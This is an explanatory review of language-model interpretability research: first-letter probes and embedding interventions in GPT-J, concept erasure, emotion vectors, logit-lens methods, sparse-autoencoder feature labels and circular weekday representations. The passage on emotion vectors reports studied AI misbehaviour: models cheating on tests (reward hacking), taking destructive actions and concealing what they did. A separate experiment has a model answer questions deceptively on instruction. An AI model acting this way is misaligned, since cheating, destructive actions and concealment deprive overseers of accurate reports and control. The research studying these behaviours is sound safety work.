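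The 98.7% accuracy reported earlier for choosing the highest of the 26 cosines was measured on the 46,893 tokens that consist only of Latin letters. These include the tokens used to train the probes, but there are more than 11 tokens per embedding dimension, so memorisation can't explain much of the result. MW and JB also tested GPT-J with a prompt that gave the first letters of "heaven" and "same", followed by an unfinished sentence about the first letter of a third token. GPT-J completed the sentence correctly for 96.7% of tokens. The two methods mostly failed on different tokens, which suggests that GPT-J does more than compare 26 cosines.

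They then removed the direction for the correct letter. For " peace", with p as the "P" direction scaled to length one, they computed

t′ = t − (t · p) p

and put t′ into the prompt in place of the token's embedding. The new vector has a cosine of exactly zero with p. In a sample of over 1,000 tokens, GPT-J still gave the right first letter for 94.5%. Since it gets about 3% wrong without any intervention, the projection cost only about two percentage points.

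### Why a cosine of zero is not neutral

These invented cosines for " peace" follow the typical pattern, slightly positive for the token's own first letter and slightly negative for most others. They assume that the probe directions are at right angles to each other:

| Probe | Original | After projection | After reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.06 | 0.00 | -0.06 |
| E | -0.01 | -0.01 | -0.01 |
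| A | -0.02 | -0.02 | -0.02 |
| T | -0.04 | -0.04 | -0.04 |

Projection sets the cosine with the "P" direction to zero, but "P" still ranks first because all the other cosines are negative. Zero is an unusually high score on the "P" direction, since most tokens that don't start with P score below zero. Setting the score to the average over all tokens would be a more neutral way to remove the direction.

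If " peace" had a cosine of 0.01 with "E" instead, "E" would rank first after projection. When MW and JB projected all 46,893 tokens, the right letter still had the highest cosine for 74.4% of them. For about two thirds of the rest, another letter in the token had the highest cosine, most often the second letter.

All 26 probes also have a negative constant term, so a token that scores zero on "P" is classified as not starting with P. If GPT-J used the probes as yes-or-no classifiers, it would have got every projected token wrong. Its behaviour fits better with comparing scores between letters, but that method would still produce far more errors than GPT-J made.

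### Stronger subtraction and a new letter

To push the score below zero, MW and JB subtracted a multiple of the component:

t′ = t − k (t · p) p

This multiplies the score by 1 − k. With k = 1 it is the projection, and with k = 2 it reflects the vector to the other side, as in the last column of the table above. The share of tokens with the right first letter fell much faster for the probes than for GPT-J:

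| k | Highest cosine | GPT-J's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 96.7% |
| 1 | 74.4% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 74.8% |

At k = 5, choosing the letter with the highest cosine gave the right answer for only 0.5% of tokens, which is worse than guessing. GPT-J's answer typically didn't change until k was about four times as large as the value that changed the probes' answer. For " contact", it still answered "C" at k = 29. GPT-J must therefore get first letters partly from something other than these 26 directions.

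The errors are nevertheless good evidence that the directions matter. After reflection, 91% of GPT-J's wrong answers were other letters of the same token, whereas general damage to the embedding should produce mostly unrelated letters. MW and JB also recorded each token's answer at the smallest tested k where it changed. The answer switched to the second letter in 42% of cases, the third in 24% and the fourth in 11%, and to a letter not in the token in only 14%. The cosines decline similarly from earlier to later letters, so the model may rely partly on the same comparison.

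Adding a direction worked better than removing one. MW and JB added the directions for three wrong letters, one at a time, to each of 100 tokens. GPT-J output the new letter in 94% of the 300 trials. Nearly all the failures involved Q, X, Y or Z, whose probes have the shortest weight vectors. When MW and JB gave all the added vectors the same length, 0.61, the success rate rose to 98%.

A shift of 0.30 almost never worked. GPT-J's token embeddings have a length of about 2, so a shift of 0.30 at right angles to the token gives a cosine of 0.15 with the new letter. Natural cosines are small enough that this should make the new letter the top one by cosine, but GPT-J still gave the old letter. A shift of 0.61 gives a cosine of 0.29. Adding a direction therefore changes the answer only when the score is well outside its normal range, and removing the normal score changes little. GPT-J responds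 to the first-letter directions, but it doesn't depend on them alone.

### Large shifts damage meaning

A changed answer could also result from general damage to the embedding. MW and JB checked for this by asking GPT-J to define the altered tokens. For " hatred", the first-letter answer changed from H to A at k = 2, but GPT-J still defined the token as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility up to k = 10. At k = 20 the definition became circular ("a feeling of hatred"), and at k = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

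The same kind of definition appeared when they pushed tokens far enough in random directions, so it has nothing to do with the letter H. They identified the distance from the centroid as the key factor. If a token is at distance 1 from the centroid and moves by s at right angles to the line between them, its new distance is

√(1 + s²)

Shifts of 0.30, 0.61 and 1.21 thus give distances of 1.04, 1.17 and 1.57. The most distant real token in GPT-J is at 1.31. With the longest of these shifts, new letters nearly always took effect, but definitions were often wrong. For example, the definition of " bare" became "to make a hole in the ground".

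*Mapping the semantic void*, a follow-up study, sampled random points at fixed distances from the centroid and had GPT-J define them. Close to the centroid, nearly all the definitions were about people who are or are not members of a group. Definitions about power, authority and states of being also appeared around distance 1. Religious orders, royalty, holes and small round objects appeared farther out. GPT-J also answered "A person who is a member of a group" when asked to define an empty string, so this seems to be its default answer when a vector carries little information.

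But distance alone doesn't destroy meaning. *Mapping the semantic void II* moved " broccoli" outwards along the line from the centroid through the token, and GPT-J still defined it as a vegetable at a distance of 145. Normalisation, which readers of the first study had raised as a likely factor, can explain the different results. It removes differences in length, so the result depends on the angle between the vector and the token's own part (the token's embedding minus the centroid). With the lengths that MW and JB measured, the cosine of this angle is about 0.50 for an ordinary embedding, 0.10 after a random shift of length 10, and almost 1 at a distance of 100 along the token's own line.

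Eventually the definition of " broccoli" failed too, possibly because a huge embedding outweighs what the layers add to the residual stream.

### Tokens moved towards tarot figures

The confound matters for the tarot directions described earlier. The researcher moved the embeddings of ten tokens, including " London", " broccoli" and " thief", along 16 directions and recorded how GPT-J's definitions changed. GPT-J defined " broccoli" as "to be silent and to be still" at a displacement of 1.45 towards the Hermit, and " transistor" as "a person who is a leader of a group of people" at 1.07 towards the Magician.

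If these shifts are at right angles to the token's own part, they put the tokens at distances of about 1.8 and 1.5, beyond any real token. The definition "the leader of a group" also resembles the definitions that random shifts produce. MW and JB's list of recurring themes for distorted embeddings includes power, religion and solitude, which happen to suit the Emperor, the Hierophant and the Hermit. A definition on one of these themes is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the figure.

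Justice is more convincing because " thief", " laundry" and " purple" all acquired definitions about being just or fair when moved along this direction, and that theme is missing from the list. But the researcher left out combinations with no obvious link between the definitions, so the success rate is unknown. A fair test would move the same tokens equally far in random directions, then ask people to match each definition to a figure without knowing which direction produced it.

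Even if a direction passes this test, the intermediate steps may not show how the model connects broccoli with solitude. Once the displacement exceeds 1, it is longer than the token's own part, so GPT-J is mostly defining the direction. *Mapping the semantic void II* found a similar switch on the line between two ordinary tokens. The definition usually jumped from one word to the other about halfway, with little sign of a blend.

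### Removing a direction or removing information

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that much of the gender information in word embeddings can remain after the gender direction is removed. Bolukbasi and colleagues had tried to remove gender bias by setting the gender projection of neutral words to zero. Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning of these words, judged by their original projections, and clustered the altered vectors into two groups without using labels. The clusters matched the words' original leaning with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

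They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.9% after the removal and 98.3% before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". The dot product of two words t and s after projecting out a gender direction g of length one explains why:

t′ · s′ = t · s − (t · g)(s · g)

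If both words have a gender score of 0.2, their dot product falls by only 0.04. Similarities between words therefore barely change, and the words still group by gender.

To leave linear probes with nothing to learn from, an intervention must give both groups the same mean vector. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that does this. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − [w · (x − μ) / (w · Δ)] Δ

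where μ is the overall mean, Δ is the difference of class means and w = Σ⁻¹Δ, with Σ as the covariance matrix. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, it measures the property with the filter w and subtracts along the pattern Δ.

In the earlier example, x₁ = s + n contains kindness and formality, and x₂ = n contains only formality. The probe's weights are (1, -1). Projecting them out gives (n + s/2, n + s/2), so both entries now contain kindness. LEACE gives (n + s̄, n), where s̄ is the average kindness. This removes kindness and leaves formality intact. MW and JB projected out probe weights, and this alone may have let some first-letter information survive.

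*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that ranking words by their scores can still help tell two groups apart when the groups have equal means. Suppose four kind words score 1, 1, 1 and -3 on some direction and four cruel words all score 0. Both groups average zero, but a kind word outranks a cruel one in 75% of pairs.

Nonlinear classifiers, such as the one Gonen and Goldberg used, may also detect information that linear probes miss. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) calls linear erasure provable but incomplete and proposes a nonlinear method with its own guarantees. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose test cases include gender in GloVe, finds that the erased property becomes harder to recover as the method keeps fewer dimensions. More thorough erasure can therefore remove more of the other information in the vectors.

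### Erasure as a test of use

If a model performs as well after we remove a direction, it may be using another copy of the same information. Jiang demonstrated this in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of zeros and ones has contained an odd number of ones so far. In this task and in one about reordering three objects, deleting the probe's direction lowered the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9%, which made it look as if they didn't need what the probe had found.

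But a new probe, trained on the altered activations, was as accurate as the old one. Jiang then kept removing directions and training new probes until a new probe did no better than chance, or until 100 of the 128 dimensions were gone. Deleting all these directions at once reduced above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task. Deleting the same number of random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

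Random deletions did more harm in a task about nested brackets, where removing 100 random directions reduced performance by 31 to 64%. A large drop on that task would therefore prove little without a comparison to random deletions. In one run, a linear probe could no longer recover the quantity after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task. It may have stored the quantity in a nonlinear form.

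*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines a filter that shrinks some directions without deleting them. Probes trained after the filtering were as accurate as before, at 89.3% on average, because they can compensate with larger weights. The model's later layers have fixed weights and cannot compensate, so such a filter may change the model's output even though it removes no information.

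In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single probe direction for truth in Gemma 2 9B while the model was under instructions to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation into a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They made two rankings of these directions, one by alignment with the probe and one by how strongly the model's answer reacted to small changes in them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

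Tiwari and colleagues then deleted groups of directions of equal size. With 16 or more directions, deleting those high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for directions high only on the probe's list and 1% for random ones. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the deletions had not simply broken it. Part of the difference is unsurprising, since one list consists of directions chosen for their effect on the answer. The gap also narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when they ranked the directions on one half of the statements and tested them on the other. Even so, a direction's close alignment with a good probe was a poor guide to its influence on the answer.

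Deleting the directions changed 90 of the model's answers on 800 statements, and 86 of those went from "True" to "False", whether or not the statement was true. The directions control the answer, but deleting them did not make the model more honest in this experiment.

### Are emotion directions mechanisms or correlates?

Even when a direction changes behaviour, researchers can disagree about what it represents. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which Hollowell partly replicated, studies 171 emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To compute each vector, the researchers had the model write stories about characters with that emotion, averaged its activations on the stories and subtracted the mean across emotions.

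To test whether emotion vectors influence the model's preferences, the researchers asked it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They gave each activity an Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses as in chess. The "blissful" vector's activation on an activity's tokens correlated with that activity's score (r = 0.71), and the "hostile" vector's activation correlated negatively (r = -0.74). The researchers then added emotion vectors to the model's activations for half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. "Blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, each vector's earlier correlation with the scores predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

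The effects differed in sign as predicted, which random damage would not produce. But the 35 emotion vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is, so they are not independent tests, and a single pleasantness direction could account for much of the agreement.

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude has functional emotions, meaning that it expresses itself and behaves in ways that resemble a person with the emotion, and that these patterns depend on the internal representations. They say this does not imply any subjective experience. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the vectors track situations instead. A model that has run out of legitimate ways to solve a task is in a situation that people often describe with words like "desperate". The "desperate" vector would then correlate with whatever drives the behaviour, and steering with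 it would work through that correlation.

Peiris points to results on reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating. Adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating, but the text showed no desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, and this time the text was agitated. In Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, vectors for pleasant emotions increased destructive actions. Vectors for paranoia and perfectionism reduced them, although perfectionism is a character trait, not an emotion.

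These results don't settle the dispute, because a desperate person can also cheat while sounding composed, and it is easy to name a fitting situation after seeing the result. Peiris therefore suggests looking at episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it was doing. Anthropic found that sparse-autoencoder features for concealment were active there but did not report whether the emotion vectors were. If they were inactive, they would fail to capture something important about the model's behaviour. We still wouldn't know whether the "desperate" vector, when active, causes the behaviour or only correlates with it. Steering with only the part of the vector that doesn't overlap with features for the situation would test this more directly.

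A simpler explanation is that the vectors respond to emotion words. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, objects that earlier studies used texts that name the emotion, so a supposed emotion circuit might only detect a word like "devastated". Sofroniew and colleagues partly answer this objection, because their vectors responded appropriately to messages that describe an emotional situation without naming the emotion, and to changes in the dose of a painkiller that a user reported taking. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* also searches for emotion circuits using texts without emotion words.

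Ruling out keywords does not show whose emotion the vector represents. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that a model can represent fear as belonging to a fictional character or the user, and that steering can work simply because the model uses concepts of emotion to predict text. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a similar arrangement of emotions by pleasantness and arousal in three open models. This is further evidence for the arrangement, but it doesn't show which interpretation is correct.

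### Controls for an intervention

Suppose a researcher shifts the embedding of "winter" towards "kind" and the model then describes winter as kinder. The most important control is to repeat the experiment with shifts of the same length in many random directions. If a tenth of them have an equally large effect on the answer, the result is only weak evidence that the model uses the kindness direction. The random directions should be drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the embeddings, because a direction in which real tokens hardly vary may affect the model differently.

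When deleting a direction, researchers should compare the effect with that of deleting another direction with similar variance. Deleting a direction along which the vectors barely vary changes almost nothing, whether or not the model uses it. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the probe direction carried no more variance than a random one, so the 0.02% drop after its deletion was uninformative. When deleting several directions, researchers should compare the effect with that of deleting the same number of random ones. Training a new probe after the deletion shows whether the information is gone.

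The shifted embedding's length and distance from the centroid should stay within the range of real tokens. It also helps to test several strengths in both directions, because a shift towards "cruel" should make the answers less kind, whereas general damage may push them the same way in either case.

Finally, the researcher needs to measure what else changed. The model should still define winter as a season, spell it correctly and give well-formed answers. Questions about beauty and warmth test for off-target effects, and the random shifts also give a baseline for these effects.

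## Can the top-ranked tokens tell us what an unknown direction means?

So far, the researcher has known which property to look for. But interpretability researchers often have a direction from inside a model and don't know what it stands for, so they rank the tokens against it and guess its meaning from the top of the list.

Many of these directions come from sparse autoencoders like the one that Tiwari and colleagues used. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the standard form:

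a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

Here x is an activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The vector a holds one strength per feature, and the function σ and a penalty during training keep most of these strengths at zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training only rewards good reconstructions from few features, so it may produce 16,000 unnamed directions.

### Resembling an input or promoting an output

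We can compare a feature's direction d with the model's embedding table or its unembedding table. Ranking the token embeddings by their score on d shows which inputs the direction resembles, because a high-scoring embedding already contains some of d before the first layer runs. Cosine similarity suits this ranking because the normalisation layers remove most differences in length.

A list from the unembedding table shows which outputs the direction promotes. If we add c times d to the final activation h, and ignore the effect on the final normalisation, the score of token y changes by

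γ(y) · (h + cd) − γ(y) · h = c γ(y) · d

The dot product therefore measures the push towards each token, and cosine similarity would wrongly leave out the length of the unembedding vector.

GPT-2 small uses the same table for input embeddings and unembedding vectors, so a list of top-ranked tokens could relate a direction to either the model's input or its output. Llama 3.1 8B has a separate table for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *VASAE* that input embeddings suit directions from early layers and that unembedding vectors may suit directions from later ones.

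### The logit lens and its successors

A 2020 blog post introduced the logit lens, which applies the unembedding table to activations from any layer:

scores = W_U norm(x)

W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the model's final normalisation. The result shows what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Researchers later replaced x with feature directions.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) finds that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for some models, such as BLOOM. In one of the paper's examples, the logit lens shows nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens first transforms the activation with a map fitted to each layer.

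Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute this map differently. They measure how a small change to an activation changes the final activations at the same and later positions in the text. Averaging over 1,000 texts gives a matrix J for each layer, and the scores become

scores = W_U norm(J x)

When J = I, this is the logit lens. Each row of W_U J is a direction for one token. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" ranked first in several layers. But the first third of the layers gave mostly noise, and the method has no direction for concepts that take more than one token to express.

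A list of top-ranked tokens may describe only a small part of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues computed vectors for concepts from prompts such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and approximated each with 16 token directions, which covered only 6 to 7% of the variance. They had the model choose an item from a category, such as a sport, and swapped in another item's vector before it answered. Swapping only the part that the token directions covered put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the vector, scaled to the same size, did so in 5%. The tokens were therefore a good guide to what the model was likely to name, but not to the rest of the vector.

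A top-ranked token can be ambiguous even when it is correct. After "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect" in Qwen3.5-2B, but "bug" alone does not show which sense is active. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) splits the difference between the two scores into contributions from features learned from the unembedding vectors, and the largest contributions come from features related to software defects. According to the paper, the text used to fit a lens can also affect which tokens the lens predicts.

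### Directions that match neither list

Arad and colleagues tested 100 autoencoder features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. For each feature, they took the top 20 tokens from the logit lens and computed two scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the model's probability for the highest-ranked token on the list.

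In the first half of the layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. A token list from the unembedding table can match inputs here because Gemma 2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding.

Two features show the difference. A feature from layer 8 had variants of "primary" at the top of its token list and an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it slightly had no clear effect, but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Another, from layer 22, had variants of "hair" at the top, an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

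In the middle layers, both scores were low. A feature there may represent an intermediate result that later layers use, rather than a word in the input or a candidate for the next word. Its nearest token may then be unrelated to what it represents.

The inputs that activate a direction can also differ in meaning from the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition and promotes words about war. Together, these suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would reveal alone.

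### What random directions look like

A meaningless direction can produce a persuasive list of ten related words. In an informal test, a researcher drew random vectors in the 1,280-dimensional embedding space of GPT-2-large and listed the ten tokens with the highest cosine similarity to each. Most lists mixed unrelated tokens. One contained both " female" and " alt", whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.06. But perhaps 20% of the lists had several tokens with something in common, such as verbs in the third person singular.

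Related tokens have similar embeddings, so a random vector that happens to be close to one token is likely to be close to related tokens too. Ten related tokens at the top of the ranking are therefore much weaker evidence of what a direction means than ten independent matches would be.

If 20% of random directions produce a list of top tokens that seems to share a theme, an autoencoder with 16,384 random directions would yield about 3,300 such lists. If meaningful directions produce one 60% of the time, seeing such a list only triples the odds that a direction is meaningful. The 20% is a rough impression, and a more imaginative reader would find a theme more often.

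The cosines themselves may not help identify what a direction means. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoder features in GPT-2 small typically have a cosine of 0.1 to 0.2 with their nearest token embedding. The best of 50,257 tokens should have a cosine of about 0.15 with a random direction in 768 dimensions, by the chance calculation given earlier. So a typical feature is about as close to its nearest token as a random direction is.

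They then trained autoencoders with an extra reward for keeping each feature close to some token. About 90% of the features in most layers now had a cosine above 0.8 with a token, and the reconstructions were as good as before. This percentage counts every feature, including any that rarely activate and can move towards a token without making the reconstructions worse. The result still suggests that how well a feature matches a token depends partly on the autoencoder's training. Zhang and colleagues caution that a token name "is not a feature explanation".

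### Token lists and definition trees

In *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, mwatkins (2024) tried to name autoencoder features from four layers of Gemma-2B. Ranking tokens by plain cosine similarity failed because the tokens closest to the centroid topped every list.

The offset that tokens share can explain this. With the lengths measured in GPT-J, a vector that contains the same offset has a cosine of about 0.75 with an ordinary unrelated token, but 0.86 with a token at the centroid. To rank above the token at the centroid, a related token must have a cosine of more than 0.46 with the vector after the offset is subtracted from both, which is far above the usual range.

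To push these tokens down, mwatkins ranked tokens by the smallest value of

(1 − cos(t, d))^p / (1 − cos(t, m))

where m is the centroid and p an adjustable exponent. This worked well for features that respond to a particular word or sequence of letters. Subtracting the centroid before computing cosines would also remove the tokens' advantage, without an exponent to adjust.

The second method prompts the model for a definition of the direction. It replaces the embedding of a rarely used token with the centroid plus 3.8 times the direction, a point about as far from the centroid as real tokens are. Gemma-2B then completes an unfinished sentence defining this token. Following the five most probable tokens at each step gives a tree of definitions.

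The tree was clearly relevant to a layer 12 feature that responds to mental images and insights, but only partly relevant to a layer 6 feature that responds to mentions of brief remarks. A reader noticed that the irrelevant parts resembled the stock definitions about groups of people that GPT-J gives for distorted embeddings. The method also puts a direction from a later layer into the input, where it may have a different meaning.

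Both methods often needed adjustment before they gave relevant results, and mwatkins already knew from example texts what the features responded to. The successes are therefore weaker evidence that the methods can interpret an unknown direction, because someone who knows the answer can try settings until the results match it. A fair test would choose the settings using some features and then apply them unchanged to others.

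Token lists also ignore context. For a feature from layer 10, mwatkins was surprised to find no numbers on the list. The same reader suggested that the feature responds to numbers only where they are likely to be years, so "94" on its own would not be close to it.

Long lists also include unrelated tokens when few tokens in the vocabulary fit the label. A reader of the tarot study objected that the 500 tokens closest to each archetype's direction looked "pretty random", and suspected that the directions were mixtures of a few simpler factors. If only 100 tokens in the vocabulary suit the Hermit, at least 400 of the 500 must be unrelated, however good the direction is. The directions could therefore still be meaningful, but a list that looks random can't serve as evidence for their labels.

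### Do tokens define their own features?

Naming directions by their nearest tokens would be much safer if every token's vector pointed along the direction of its own meaning. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this must be so for activations:

1. Transformers pass information on through linear maps, such as the unembedding matrix. If a property is readable through such a map in every context c, there is a vector w for which w · h(c) gives its value, where h(c) is the activation.
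2. Two contexts with the same value have the same projection on w. They differ only at right angles to w, so the relevant part of every activation lies in one fixed subspace. For a yes-or-no property, this is a single line with direction d.
3. The token "France" expresses the property of being about France, so its activation must lie on that line.

The first step already assumes that one vector reads the property in every context, which is most of what the second step concludes. The third step does not follow, because only the relevant part of the activation has to lie on the line. The activation of "France" also represents that the word is a noun, names a country and is capitalised.

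Suppose activations have two entries, the first of which represents France, and that the token "France" has activation (1, 3) while a sentence about Paris has (1, −3). A linear map that picks out the first entry gives 1 for both, but their cosine is −0.8. When Saurez and colleagues use tokens as directions, they first subtract the average over all the class tokens to remove what countries have in common. This step would be unnecessary if activations lay exactly on the lines for their own properties.

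Saurez and colleagues wrote descriptions that avoid the class name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", and compared them with the class token in the output of each attention head, a part of the model that moves information between positions in the text. In LLaMA 3 8B, the descriptions were on average more similar to their own class token than to the others in 86 to 98% of heads, depending on the task. This is good evidence that a description and its class token share a component, but not that their directions are equal.

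They also classified descriptions by their projections on the class tokens, without any training. With six classes in each set, the best head in LLaMA 3 8B classified 84% of animal descriptions and 52% of emotion descriptions correctly. The best head in GPT-2 small got 25% and 17%, compared with 17% for guessing. Choosing the best head makes these figures hard to interpret, so the result for all heads is more convincing. If each of LLaMA's 1,024 heads separated the six classes perfectly but matched each class to a token at random, and the heads were independent, the best head would still get at least five classes right about half the time.

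The experiments start from a known token and use activations to find related contexts. They don't justify using the embedding table to name an unknown direction. That would require the converse, that every feature has its own token, and many useful properties may not have one.

### Testing a label

A researcher can test a label by using it to make predictions, rather than by judging whether it sounds right. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do this for both inputs and outputs. For inputs, a language model reads only the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first five activate the feature more on average. For outputs, they separately amplify the feature and two random others while the model writes, and a judge has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

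For features in Gemma 2's residual stream, labels based on unembedding lists passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for labels based on activating texts. Labels based on activating texts did better on the input test, passing 85.6% of the time for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, compared with 71.2% for labels based on unembedding lists. Combining both sources usually gave the best results.

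Token lists can also help find inputs that activate a feature when no text in a collection does. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that had never activated on the available texts and used each feature's token lists and labels to build as many as 1,600 prompts for it. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream. With so many attempts, some prompts might activate a feature by chance, so prompts built from random tokens would be a useful comparison.

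The same blind matching works for token lists. A judge sees a label and three lists, one from the labelled feature and two from other features, and picks the list that fits the label. The researcher should also have random directions labelled in the same way. If judges match those labels correctly as often as the labels of real features, the test is too easy.

Held-out tokens show whether a label is too broad or too narrow. The researcher writes the label from the top tokens in one half of the vocabulary. Someone who hasn't seen the scores then marks which tokens in the other half fit the label, and these should score higher than the rest. As with probes, all forms of a word have to stay in the same half. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a feature that was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" but consistently activated most strongly on the word "forever". If "eternal" and "lasting"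 score no higher than unrelated words, the label is too broad.

Looking beyond the top of the ranking also helps. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) plots the scores of all tokens for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One feature's purpose was unclear from its top tokens and example texts, but the full plot had two humps, one for tokens that start with a space and one for tokens that don't. Another feature seemed from its top tokens to promote pairs of capital letters after a space, but the full ranking showed that it promotes tokens in capitals generally.

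To find such patterns automatically, they test whether a given set of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing", is concentrated at one end of the ranking. The test only finds sets that someone has thought of, and it can mislead. For example, one feature scored highly for boys' names but not girls' names, but it had to do with gender more broadly. It also promoted titles such as "Mr", its lowest-ranked tokens were strongly female, and it often activated on punctuation after "he" or "his".

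## Is every property a direction?

Using a single score for a property means assuming that one number is enough to describe it, that this number rises steadily as the property increases, and that the same line works for people, weather and cities. Kindness may meet all these conditions, but many properties don't. For example, one number cannot describe the day of the week, and being an animal does not come in degrees. Grand and colleagues limit their study to properties that fit on one line and note that others may need more dimensions.

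### The days of the week on a circle

Place the seven days on a circle of radius 1 in calendar order, with Monday at angle 0 and 51.4 degrees between neighbours. Suppose a researcher treats Monday and Sunday as the two ends of the week and uses d = Sunday − Monday, scaled to length one, as the direction:

| Day | Vector | Score on d |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | -0.43 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | -0.97 |
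| Wednesday | (-0.22, 0.97) | -0.78 |
| Thursday | (-0.90, 0.43) | 0.00 |
| Friday | (-0.90, -0.43) | 0.78 |
| Saturday | (-0.22, -0.97) | 0.97 |
| Sunday | (0.62, -0.78) | 0.43 |

The ranking runs Tuesday, Wednesday, Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Friday, Saturday, so neither seed word is at its own end of the scale. No other direction in the plane orders the week either. A day's score on a direction at angle φ is the cosine of the difference between the day's angle and φ, which rises along one half of the circle and falls along the other. Of the seven steps around the circle from one day to the next, at most four can therefore raise the score, and at most four can lower it. Ordering the days from Monday to Sunday would require six steps that all raise the score or all lower it.

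Two directions at right angles are enough to identify the day, because together they give its angle on the circle. The circle also makes calendar arithmetic simple. Adding two days is a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day, and going from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

A researcher could still fit a direction that ranks the seven vectors from Monday to Sunday, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a fitted direction can reproduce any ratings of so few tokens. That direction would rely on accidental differences outside the plane of the circle, and would probably fail on new tokens such as "Mon" and "Tue".

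### Circles in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles in the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude span a plane, but if they vary independently, two separate directions can describe them. Dog breeds also take up several dimensions, but a dog has only one breed, so each breed can have its own direction. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate narrows the other down to two values.

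They searched for irreducible features by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and measured how closely the resulting points fit the definition of irreducibility. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th.

They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got 8, about as many as by guessing, although it has the circle too. The intervention on the two larger models had three steps:

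1. Find a plane in which the activations for the starting day form a circle, using only their five main components.
2. Move the activation to another day's position on the circle, and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts.
3. Compare the model's scores for the original answer and for the answer that fits the new day.

In early layers, this intervention changed the scores almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing all five components. When Engels and colleagues moved the activation to points across the disc, Mistral's top answer depended mainly on the angle.

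The circle is thus enough to carry information about the starting day to the answer, but this doesn't explain how the model does the addition. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Feucht and others for the claim that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle to compute.

### What lies between Monday and Tuesday?

A representation manifold is a curve or surface on which position represents the value of a property. Modell and others formalised the idea in 2025. If the weekday circle is a representation manifold, points between Monday and Tuesday should also be meaningful. Engels and colleagues saw gaps between the days, but they also found that "very late on Monday" lies closer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, which suggested a continuous representation of time.

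Gupta and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by drawing a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days of the week. Equal steps around the ring at layer 2 had very unequal effects on the output, which barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Wurgaft and others reported smooth changes earlier in 2026, but they intervened close to the output, where few layers remain to amplify or suppress a difference.

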